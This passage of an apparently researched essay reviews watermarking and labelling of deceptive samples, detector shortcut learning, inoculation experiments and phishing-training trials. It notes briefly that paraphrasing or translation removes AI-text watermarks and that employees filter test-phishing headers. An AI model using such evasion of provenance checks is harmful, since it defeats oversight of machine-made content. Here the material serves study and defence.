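z = (G − gT) / sqrt(Tg(1 − g))

Suppose g is 0.5 and a text of 200 tokens has 130 green ones. An unwatermarked text of that length would have 100 on average, with a standard deviation of sqrt(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. This is above the threshold of 4, so the detector would report a watermark. The expected rate of false alarms at that threshold is about 3 in 100,000.

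Watermarks are much harder to detect in short messages. A 40-token scam text with the same 65% share of green tokens has 26 of them, which gives a z of only 1.90. At that share, a text needs about 178 tokens to reach a z of 4. Detection is also difficult in predictable text, because a small increase in a token's score rarely changes which word the model picks when only one fits.

Companies now widely use a related method. The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark machine-generated content since August 2026. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). A model normally picks at random among suitable words. SynthID-Text draws that randomness from a secret key, so in its gentlest setting it leaves the odds of each word in a single response unchanged.

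*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. The models answered 500 open-ended questions with the watermark, without it, and without it again using a different random seed. Adding the watermark changed the prose no more than changing the seed did. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found the watermark in only 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages.

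This detector would make a poor mail filter. If 100 of 10,000 passages carried the mark, it would find 39 of them and raise 99 false alarms, a precision of 0.28. But Nemecek and colleagues scored the texts with a simple average, and a trained detector might find more. They could not test the settings that Anthropic or Google use.

A provider's watermark is also unsuitable for defanging because it indicates only that Claude probably helped with a text. That is true of many honest emails, so a filter could not block everything that carries the watermark. Someone who wants to mark deceptive samples needs their own watermark key and a model that will apply it.

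Collected samples are even harder to mark because a person has already chosen the words. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, had a language model rewrite existing text while adding a watermark. In open-ended text such as books, the mark was easy to detect and the meaning survived, but most approaches struggled with computer code. For a real phishing email, the rewriting may do more damage than the mark, because it replaces the criminal's wording with a model's and introduces the machine style that detectors learned so easily in the training experiments described earlier.

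### What editing does to a watermark

Copying leaves a statistical watermark intact, and light editing usually leaves enough of it to detect. Nemecek and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and report that paraphrasing with a second model substantially weakens the watermark and that translation removes it. Anthropic likewise expects Claude's watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. This fits the published research, but few outsiders can check it because Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organisations.

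A watermark can survive more editing in a long text than in a short one. A long article can lose half its marked words and still have hundreds, while a two-sentence scam message has few to start with.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people can tamper with or remove watermarks and metadata, but that both are still useful, for example in helping researchers follow machine-made content as it spreads. That view is reasonable for careless copying, where nobody is trying to remove the mark.

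### Traces in models trained on marked text

A watermark can leave a detectable trace in a model trained on the marked text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call such text "radioactive" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They used Llama-2-chat-7B to write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with and without a green-list watermark. They then trained Llama-1-7B on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the pairs were marked. Because the same model wrote both kinds of text, the comparison separates the effect of the watermark from that of machine authorship.

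The usual watermark test worked poorly on the trained model's output, because the model learns to prefer green words only after sequences it saw in training. Sander and colleagues instead fed the model new marked text and checked whether the words it predicted next were green too often. When 5% of the training text was marked, a model that had never seen marked text would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a result this strong. This test required access to the model's internal scores. With access only to its answers, they needed about 10% of the training text to be marked.

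The mark did little harm to the trained model. Its average score on four benchmarks was 15.8 when none of the training text was marked and 15.7 when all of it was. On a fifth, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 33.6 with no text marked, 35.0 with half marked and 31.0 with all marked.

Two later papers are consistent with these findings. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), the watermark's z-score fell from about 20 in the marked text to about 6 in the output of a model trained on it, still above the detection threshold of 4. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that small models trained on mathematical reasoning marked with TextSeal, a newer watermark, did as well on two mathematics tests as a model trained on unmarked reasoning, although there was only one such model for comparison.

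A publisher could use the same kind of test to check whether someone had trained a phishing generator on a released collection, but the collection would have to be large. In the experiment by Sander and colleagues, 5% of the training text was about 700,000 tokens, or 3,500 emails of 200 tokens each. The test also needs a model that predicts words, so it can't be applied directly to a detector that only outputs "phishing" or "legitimate".

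### Do detectors learn the mark?

Studies of text watermarks test whether a classifier without the key can tell marked writing from unmarked, but they don't train a phishing detector on marked samples to see whether it learns to rely on the mark. In *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (2023), a small neural network recognised text with a green-list watermark with 71% accuracy, while logistic regression managed about 56%, barely better than guessing. In *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024), a stronger classifier reached 80% to 83% for one model. Similar classifiers failed to detect the watermark in *REMARK-LLM* (2023). Some text watermarks therefore give a detector a shortcut, but others may not.

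The best experiment on whether altered samples still train detectors used speech. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained two fake-speech detectors on the same recordings, but added an inaudible watermark to every fake in one training set. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes at the same rate as it flags real speech. Guessing would give 50%.

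| Which test recordings carried the mark | Error, trained without marks | Error, trained with marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Neither | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The second detector looked almost perfect on a test set marked like its training data. But at its normal threshold, it missed 80% of unmarked fakes, while the other detector missed 37%. It also flagged 58% of real recordings as fake when they carried the mark, compared with 0.3% for the other detector. Two other detector designs failed in the same way. The experiment changed only the mark, and the results match what we would expect from the naive Bayes example for [LINK].

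Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector whose vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of watermarked fake speech. Watermarking 100 genuine recordings raised false alarms from 4 to 13, but the detector still caught nearly every fake, with or without a watermark. It had apparently learned other signs of synthetic speech besides the watermark from its larger and more varied training data.

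Visible marks can have the same effect. Many video generators put a logo or similar overlay on their output. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) trained or adapted ten detectors on marked generated videos and unmarked real ones. Detection of generated videos fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points when the overlays were missing. Editing an unmarked area of the same size lowered detection by at most 2 points, so damage from the editing explains only a small part of the fall. The drop was 11 to 14 points for videos from Sora 2 and 3 to 6 for those from Pika and Open-Sora 2. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to how prominent the marks are. If they are right, a banner across a fake news picture would be a worse risk than a faint logo.

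The share of marked samples also matters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes an image classifier that had learned only the watermark on pictures of zebras and classified every unmarked picture as a horse. When about a quarter of the images were marked, the mark changed accuracy by only 3.6%.

None of these experiments used phishing emails, but the same situation can now arise by accident in phishing collections. If a researcher has Claude write the phishing half and takes the legitimate half from old human-written mail, only the phishing half carries a watermark. I expect this to do little additional harm, because a detector can already tell the halves apart by the machine-written style of the phishing emails. The watermark would matter more if the two halves were otherwise well matched.

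### Removing the mark before training

A developer could delete the marks before training. This works well for visible labels, even if the developer misses a few. If "TRAINING EXAMPLE" remains on 1% of the phishing emails and on none of the legitimate ones, the naive Bayes model adds only ln(0.99/1.00) = −0.01 to the score of a real phishing email for lacking the label, compared with −2.25 for a missing [LINK].

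The leftover labels could still cause errors in messages that contain them. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) reports an experiment on film reviews in which certain actors' names appeared almost exclusively in either positive or negative reviews. The names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when those reviews contained a name associated with negative ones. A detector trained on data with a few leftover labels might likewise flag a security team's legitimate newsletter because it includes the words "training example".

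A developer can delete the label only if they know what to look for, so a publisher should use one exact wording in one fixed place and document it. This makes the label just as easy for anyone else to remove.

A statistical watermark can't be removed by deleting particular words, so the alternative is to mark both classes. Müller and Debus retrained their detector on the original recordings plus a copy in which all the speech, real and fake, carried the mark. Its error on unmarked recordings was 14.4%, close to the 13.8% of the detector trained only on unmarked ones, and marking real speech no longer caused false alarms. For email, the same model would have to rewrite the legitimate messages with the same watermark key. That would remove the shortcut, but it would also leave the collection without any human writing.

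### Hidden headers in simulated phishing

Companies already use deceptive samples with a hidden mark to test their own staff. They send harmless imitation phishing emails and record who clicks. KnowBe4's *Identify a Phishing Security Test* explains that KnowBe4's test emails carry a header named X-PHISHTEST by default. The header appears in the email's technical details, which most readers never open. Doug (2018), an administrator writing on a Cisco forum, quotes the header's full text, which identifies the email as an authorised phishing test.

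These marks help the organisation's own software. A mail filter would otherwise stop many of the tests, so administrators set it to let through any email with the header. PhishingBox, another vendor, gives instructions for the same header name. Hoxhunt's *Optional mail flow rule* describes a fixed string hidden in the email's content that lets security staff recognise a test when an employee forwards it to them.

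Employees can use the header too. *Because phishing your own employees is dumb…*, a forum post, explains how to set up a mail rule that sorts test emails into their own category. The post doesn't show how many people do this. KnowBe4 recommends replacing the default header with a custom one, which defeats a rule copied from a forum. But an employee can find the custom header in the technical details of one known test and write a new rule. This may not work on every system. In *Attack Simulation*, a post on a Microsoft forum, Em found nothing in the headers of Microsoft's test emails to base a rule on.

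Filtering could make training look more effective than it is. Suppose 10% of a company's staff click on a test email. If a fifth of those people then set up a mail rule to filter out tests, and everyone else behaves as before, the next test will record a click rate of 8%, though nobody has become better at recognising phishing. The header that marks tests can also mislead a detector. If a company trains one on emails that staff have reported, and some of those are tests, the header will be a perfect sign of phishing in the training data, but criminals won't include it in their emails.

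### Labels that people see

A label has to do more for people than for software. Readers have to notice and understand it, it has to stay on the item when someone shares it, and readers have to remember later that the content was false. A label could meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a banner across a fake news picture may be easy to notice but disappear when someone crops the picture for a group chat.

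General assessments of labels are mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warning labels on AI-generated content can help to reduce the spread of misinformation. But *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) says that visible marks are easy to remove and that it is hard to guarantee ordinary users understand them. Neither statement comes with measurements of whether people notice labels, crop them out or remember them later. Both also concern labels that identify content as machine-made, which is a different message from "training example" or "this claim is false", since a machine-made story can be true.

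A proper comparison would show people the same false story with and without a label, let them share it, and ask a week later whether they believed the claim. Asking only whether they had seen the label would not measure belief, the most important outcome for disinformation. Unlike a phishing email, which does its harm when someone acts on it, a false story does some of its harm once someone believes it.

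A course can keep the label from giving away the answer by showing the email unlabelled, asking for a verdict, and then revealing the label with an explanation. Simulated phishing already works roughly this way. The learner practises on the original message, but the sample is unprotected until the reveal. Someone may forward it or take a screenshot, or close the page before seeing the correction. Leaving early does little harm if the sample is a parcel email with a dead link, but a learner who has just read a false story about a vaccine or an election may leave believing it. Corrections to such stories should therefore follow each answer immediately, not come at the end of the course.

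## Laboratory experiments with learners

Inoculation theory is the strongest theoretical case for teaching with weakened examples. William McGuire and other psychologists developed it in the early 1960s. They proposed that exposure to a weakened version of a misleading argument, together with its refutation, prepares a person to resist the full argument later, much as a vaccine prepares the body to resist a disease. But they weakened their examples differently from how someone defangs a phishing email.

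### What "weakened" meant

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) tested 168 students on four health beliefs that almost nobody questioned, such as the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year. He reasoned that people seldom hear such beliefs attacked and so have little practice defending them.

Some students read a 600-word defence that mentioned two arguments against a belief and then refuted them in detail. For example, one argument against yearly check-ups was that they would swamp medical facilities. Later in the same two-hour session, the students read a strong attack on the belief, also about 600 words long, and then rated their belief on a 15-point scale.

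| What students read about the belief | Average belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack using the refuted arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack using new arguments | 9.96 |
| Refutation and supporting arguments, then attack using new arguments | 11.25 |

The refutation gave almost complete protection against the arguments it covered but almost none against new ones, unless students had also read arguments in favour of the belief. Earlier experiments had found some protection against new arguments, but less than against refuted ones. The weaker protection against new arguments matters for phishing, because the next scam a learner meets will rarely match the one in the lesson.

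*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, with two to seven days between the defence and the attack. Students who had read refuted counterarguments held on to their beliefs better than those who had read supporting arguments or nothing, so the basic effect can last at least a few days.

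These experiments weakened an argument by stating it briefly and refuting it. Replacing the link in the Tarnwick email with [LINK], or the company with Fennick Post, removes a means of causing harm but leaves the small fee and the 24-hour deadline about as persuasive as before. An explanation of the trick would make even an email with a real company and a working link a weakened dose in McGuire's sense, while defanging the email without explaining it would not. Inoculation theory is therefore a reason to explain samples to learners, but not a reason to alter them.

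McGuire also had a simpler goal than someone teaching people to recognize phishing. He wanted people to keep a belief, so more resistance was always better. People reading email have to reject fake parcel notices and still pay genuine ones.

### Lessons built on invented stories

More recent experiments mostly teach people to recognise general techniques rather than answer particular arguments. The best-known example is Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player spreads fake news to gain followers without losing all credibility, and learns six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories.

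In the first evaluation, published in 2019, Roozenbeek and van der Linden asked about 14,000 players to rate the reliability of the same five news items before and after the game. Two items were real news, and the researchers had invented the three false ones, including a claim that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. Ratings of the false items fell by a Cohen's d of at least 0.30, while ratings of the real ones changed by 0.04 at most. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

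That evaluation had no control group. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 198 people to play either Bad News or Tetris and had them rate 18 invented false tweets and three true ones. Ratings of the false tweets fell further in the Bad News group (d = 0.60). The paper does not report the ratings of the true tweets.

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five short videos about emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. They tested the videos in six randomised trials with 6,464 people and a YouTube field study with 22,632. They report that the videos made people better at recognising the techniques, telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content, and deciding what to share.

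Recognising a technique when a researcher asks about it is easier than noticing it unprompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that inoculation improves recognition in direct tests. They tested whether lessons on emotional manipulation also changed what people did in a feed, and found only a limited effect.

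A British experiment was more encouraging. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people real misinformation posts on a simulated social media platform. Both an inoculation lesson and a "false" tag on the posts reduced engagement with them, and the lesson reduced it more.

Few experiments show how long such effects last. The meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covers 42 studies with 42,530 people, and 35 of those studies measured the effect immediately after the lesson. Only 12 reported how well people told credible information from misinformation.

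### Better judgement or more distrust

When people trust false stories less, they may have become better at telling true from false (discernment), or they may trust all stories less. A test that contains only false stories can't distinguish the two, because a person who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators, separates them. Call it a hit when someone rejects a false story and a false alarm when they reject a true one. A standard measure of discernment is then

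d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The table gives invented results for someone who judges 100 false and 100 true stories.

| | Hits (of 100 false stories) | False alarms (of 100 true stories) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60 | 20 | 1.09 |
| Afterwards, if only distrust rose | 75 | 34 | 1.09 |
| Afterwards, if discernment improved | 75 | 20 | 1.52 |

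Hits rise from 60 to 75 in both cases, so a researcher who ignored the true stories would report the same success for both. The difference matters even more outside the laboratory, where true stories are more common. If 100 of 1,000 stories are false, the more distrustful reader would reject 15 more false stories than before, but also 126 more true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, made this objection to the research on Bad News and on Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. They reanalysed five published papers, measuring discernment by the area under the curve (AUC) because participants had rated stories on a seven-point scale. The AUC is the chance that someone rates a random true story as more trustworthy than a random false one, with ties counting as half.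 An AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment. They measured distrust on a scale from −1 to 1, with higher numbers meaning more reluctance to accept any story as true.

| Experiment | People | AUC before and after | Distrust before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Tetris, 2020 | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
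| Go Viral!, 2021 | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Control group, 2021 | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

Distrust rose clearly after both games. Discernment improved slightly in the 2019 evaluation but not detectably in the 2020 randomised trial. It also improved after Go Viral!, but almost as much in the control group, so most of that gain probably came from retaking the test.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham traced the 2019 gain to the choice of true stories. The two stories were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Nearly everyone had heard both, so a more distrustful player would still have believed them. The 2020 trial used more obscure true stories, such as poor television ratings for the Super Bowl. People gave true stories the highest possible rating 60% of the time in 2019 but about 10% in 2020.

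If a test pairs invented falsehoods with real headlines from famous stories, people can sort many of them by whether they have heard the story before, much as a detector can rely on a shortcut. A phishing quiz could have the same fault if all its fake emails came from invented companies and all its genuine ones from familiar brands. Learners would score well by trusting the names they knew, but that habit would make them vulnerable to phishers who impersonate brands such as PayPal.

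Independent experiments have mostly supported the objection. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) ran four versions of the 2020 trial with a total of 353 Canadian undergraduates, using eight true tweets instead of three. After playing Bad News, participants believed false tweets less (d = 0.58), but they also believed true tweets less (d = 0.51), and they did not get better at telling true tweets from false ones.

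The result doesn't depend on invented test items either. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, tested 2,188 Bad News players on misinformation that had gone viral, and concluded that the game protected them against it. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, list the signal-detection results for those data. In an experiment with 1,216 players, discernment barely changed (d = 0.02) while distrust rose by 0.37. Scepticism learned from invented stories therefore carried over to real ones, but the players were no better at identifying the false ones.

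In 2023 Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 adults recruited from Indian universities and found a substantial improvement in discernment (d = 0.45). However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues used the same headlines with 150 people of Indian nationality but swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no significant improvement. Their sample could reliably detect an effect of 0.30, so the result doesn't rule out a smaller one.

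### Replies from inoculation researchers

Basol and colleagues had already replied to part of this objection in 2021. They acknowledged that trust in true news sometimes fell, but argued that the effect was small and varied so much that it probably came from the particular stories in the tests.

A much larger reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), covered 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 people. Inoculation consistently improved discernment and did not make people more distrustful in general.

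Simchon and colleagues have far more data than the earlier critics, so their average should be more precise. But Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as false stories with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, combining more of them would not remove it. The meta-analysis raised Stafford's confidence in inoculation, but he still sees room for doubt because independent researchers found that it increased scepticism without improving discernment.

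The two sides may also disagree because they studied different lessons. The critics mainly studied Bad News, whereas the meta-analysis includes videos, which might teach discernment better than a game that asks people to produce falsehoods. Many of the changes in discernment that Seabrooke and colleagues list for the Bad News experiments are positive but tiny, and pooling thousands of people can make a tiny gain detectable. The lack of any rise in distrust is harder to reconcile with the Bad News results. Some inoculation lessons probably improve discernment a little, but a teacher shouldn't assume that a particular lesson does so without testing it on genuine material too.

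Teaching people to spot false statements does not have to make them distrust true ones. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports separate results for true and false statements that supported or opposed climate action. A lesson about accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements in favour of delay (an effect of 0.11) and made no meaningful difference to their judgement of true ones.

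Practice with feedback may also limit distrust. In a 2024 experiment with 2,558 people, Leder and colleagues had one group play Bad News and then complete feedback exercises, while another only played the game. According to figures Seabrooke and colleagues compiled, distrust rose by 0.16 with the exercises and 0.35 without them. Discernment rose by only 0.06 with the exercises and did not change significantly without them.

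Feedback has not always helped, though. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023), some of the 282 participants practised on many true and false headlines and received feedback on their answers. Others played Bad News or received no training. Seabrooke and colleagues list this trial as showing no detectable difference in discernment.

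### The address tricks that lessons teach

Phishing lessons often teach people to read web addresses, and an invented address can show only the tricks its author knows about. Fernando and Arachchilage (2019), in *Why Johnny can't rely on anti-phishing educational interventions to protect himself*, say that anti-phishing games usually make up their addresses from a list of tricks that Garera and colleagues published in 2007. The list has four entries:

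- a string of numbers in place of a site's name
- a familiar name placed after the real domain, as in unrelated.example/tarnwick
- a very long site name with a familiar one inside it
- a misspelled or unknown domain

To see whether the list was still current, Fernando and Arachchilage downloaded 10,078 verified phishing addresses from PhishTank in May 2019. Only 1.03% used numbers in place of a name. The paper gives the 2007 share as 63.6% in one place and 33.32% in another, but the share fell sharply either way. Phishers still used long site names, with slightly more added characters on average than in 2007.

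The words in the addresses had changed too. "Signin" appeared in 23.3% of the 2007 addresses and 2.9% of the newer ones, while "ebayisapi", a term from eBay's own addresses, fell from 13.9% to 0.02%. A teacher who invented addresses from the old list would train people to notice words that phishers had largely stopped using.

The paper also reports that use of the trick of placing a familiar name after the real domain fell from 39.7% to 26.9%, but the second figure is doubtful. PhishTank named the impersonated organisation for only 2,718 addresses, or 27.0% of the total, so the figure seems to show how often PhishTank identified a target rather than how often phishers used the trick.

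Fernando and Arachchilage propose that lessons cover two more tricks. One is the use of https, which encrypts the connection but doesn't show whether a site is legitimate. The share of phishing addresses in the collection that used https rose from 1.3% in 2015 to 37.6% in early 2019. The course that Winokur and colleagues gave alongside the Nebulon emails taught "http" as a warning sign. That is reasonable advice by itself, but a learner could easily conclude from it that "https" means an address is safe.

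The other proposed addition is an address with foreign characters that look like ordinary letters, such as a Cyrillic "a" in "apple". It deserves a mention because readers can hardly notice the substitution, but only 24 addresses in the collection (about 0.24%) had international characters. That makes them rarer than the number trick that the paper dismisses as insignificant.

The study compares a Google blacklist from 2007 with volunteers' reports to PhishTank, so part of the change it reports may come from the different sources. It examined addresses and tested no learners, so its claim that existing lessons do not help people detect current phishing is an inference from the age of the material. The 2019 addresses are now old too, so a teacher should check a recent collection before choosing which tricks to teach.

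### Which alterations suit which lesson

A sample whose link has been replaced with "[LINK]" can't teach people to judge web addresses, because it contains no address to examine. To judge tarnwick-parcels.example/pay, a learner has to find the part that identifies the site's owner and compare it with the company's real address.

A surrogate address works if it keeps the original trick. If the criminal replaced the "i" in Tarnwick with a "1", the version with an invented brand should use an address like fenn1ck-post.example, and the teacher must first tell the class that the genuine address is fennick-post.example. Genuine emails in the exercise must also use ".example" addresses, or learners will discover that the ending means fake. The exercise teaches people to compare two addresses, but not to remember or look up their own bank's real address.

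Disabling the link changes the sample less. A picture of the email, or plain text with nothing to click, still shows the full address. If the original link displayed one address and led to another, the teacher has to print both, because learners can no longer hover over the link to see its destination. Someone could still type the address into a browser, so teachers should use this method only with sites that are already offline or with reserved addresses.

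A lesson on urgency can replace the address with [LINK], because "Please pay within 24 hours" puts the same pressure on the reader whatever the address is. Most lessons on false authority can do the same, since the supposed manager's demand for immediate payment remains intact. Replacing the company with an invented one is more of a problem in lessons on authority, because learners may feel no pressure from an authority they have never heard of.

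However, these lessons are more likely to teach distrust. Genuine companies set deadlines, and real managers send short, bossy emails. A class that sees urgency only in fake messages could learn to reject every urgent message, as Bad News players rejected more true stories. As with detectors, the remedy is to include genuine messages with the same feature and the same alterations. But if all the links are hidden, learners won't be able to tell some genuine notices from fakes, and the right answer is to check the company's website instead of guessing.

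None of the experiments above randomly assigned learners to altered and unaltered versions of the same samples, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so. The effects of realistic wording, familiar brands and complete addresses on what people learn from phishing lessons have also not been established. The inoculation experiments can't show how altering examples affects learning, because they compare a lesson with a different activity or with no lesson, never with a lesson that differs only in how its examples were altered.

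A suitable trial would give three groups the same explanations and the same example emails, altered in different ways. One group would see the original names and addresses with the links disabled, another would see placeholders, and the third would see invented brands with matching addresses. A week later, all three would judge new, unaltered phishing and genuine emails. The researchers would report hits and false alarms separately for phishing and genuine emails that differ in wording and for those that differ only in their addresses. The differences between good lessons are likely to be small, so the groups would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, each would need about 400 people.

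## Field trials of simulated phishing at work

Companies send their own staff simulated phishing emails with a working link, which usually leads to a page that explains the trick instead of one that steals a password. Researchers call this embedded training because the lesson comes during ordinary work, right after the mistake.

Simulated phishing emails are about as lightly defanged as a sample can be. They look and work like real phishing, apart from a hidden header in some cases, and the employer removes only the harm that would follow from falling for them. If lifelike samples were enough to teach people, these trials should show it.

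### Four trials with control groups

UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, ran the largest of these trials. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing among 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Those in the control group who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either a page of tips or a series of questions, and covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for.

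The training probably reduced clicking, but only slightly. On average across the hospital's ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, and the rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%).

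By contrast, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an earlier trial in which employees assigned to receive lessons clicked more often than those who weren't. Over 15 months, a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half of them saw a lesson page if they fell for one, for instance by entering a password, and the other half saw no lesson. The lesson group clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), and the control group clicked on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks).

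Lain and colleagues suspect that the lesson page gave people a false sense of security. Of the employees who remembered seeing it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had rescued them from a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 employees sent the questionnaire completed it.

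Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of the lesson from that of the reminder that comes with it. In their study, 4,554 employees received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Training reduced later mistakes compared with a control group, but a message that only warned of consequences for failing again worked at least as well. Showing the lesson a day later made no clear difference. Rewards for reporting phishing didn't help, nor did requiring the most susceptible employees to go through the lesson.

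In all three trials, only people who had fallen for a test saw a lesson. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, describe a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, in which training came before the test. One group took a lecture-style course, another took the course plus an interactive exercise, and a control group of 462 took neither. In the test, 10.5% of the trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the controls.

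The evidence in that paper doesn't fully support its title. The control group was so small that a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from a click rate 2 percentage points lower to one 3.5 points higher, a range that includes a benefit as large as the hospital's. Early figures from the same project, by contrast, were misleadingly favorable to training. In a poster covering about 4,000 employees, Rozema and Davis reported that interactive training had increased reporting of phishing by 37%. In the full trial, 9.9% of that group reported the test email, compared with 8.9% of the controls, a difference that chance could easily explain.

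### The email matters more than the lesson

The choice of email changed click rates far more than any lesson did. The table gives the percentage of hospital employees who clicked on each of the ten emails, with the four trained groups averaged.

| Subject of the email | Supposed sender | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vacation policy | Human resources | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| New dress code | Human resources | 30.0 | 27.1 |
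| Speeding fine | A generic traffic authority | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Evacuation plan | Human resources | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| DocuSign document | Someone at a financial-sounding domain | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| Medical file on OneDrive | An unknown doctor | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Shared file on OneDrive | An unknown person | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Benefits enrolment | Human resources | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Stolen password | IT support | 3.4 | 1.1 |
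| Suspended Outlook account | IT security | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Training lowered the click rate most for the evacuation email, by about 3 percentage points. In the control group, the click rates for the most and least successful emails differed by 29 percentage points.

An employer could easily mistake the effect of changing the email for the effect of training. If a security team sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June, the click rate would fall from 31.0% to 1.6%, a drop of 95%, without any training, judging by the control group.

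*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a common design for such a programme. The organisers sent simulated emails every month for a year, took a baseline in January before any mandatory training, and never sent anyone the same template twice. This prevents people from recognising an old test, but each person's later results then come from different emails, which may be easier. To separate that effect from learning, the organisers would need an untrained group that received the same emails. It also helps to send the emails in a different random order to each person, as Lain and colleagues did in their 2021 trial, so that an easy email doesn't lower everyone's click rate in the same month.

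A single test is also a poor guide to who needs training. In the first month of the hospital trial, 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and fell for the last one.

The hospital's results also suggest that a phishing email doesn't need a famous brand to be convincing. Between 1.6% and 11.1% of the control group clicked on the emails that imitated DocuSign, OneDrive or Outlook. The two most successful emails named no outside company and posed as the employer's human resources department. A fifth of the control group clicked on the speeding fine, which came from no particular authority. Replacing DocuSign with an invented company would therefore leave some of the strongest pretexts unchanged. But the emails differed in subject as well as sender, so the effect of the DocuSign name alone can't be determined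 from these results.

### The NIST Phish Scale

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created the Phish Scale in 2019 to help interpret click rates. According to Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), who work at NIST, the scale rates how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. NIST (2023) has published a user guide.

The rating has two parts. One is the number of cues, meaning visible signs that something is wrong, such as a suspicious web address or odd formatting. The other is premise alignment, or how well the email's story fits the recipient's work. Rozema and Davis reproduce the grid that combines them:

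| Cues | Weak fit | Medium fit | Strong fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many | Easy | Medium | Medium |

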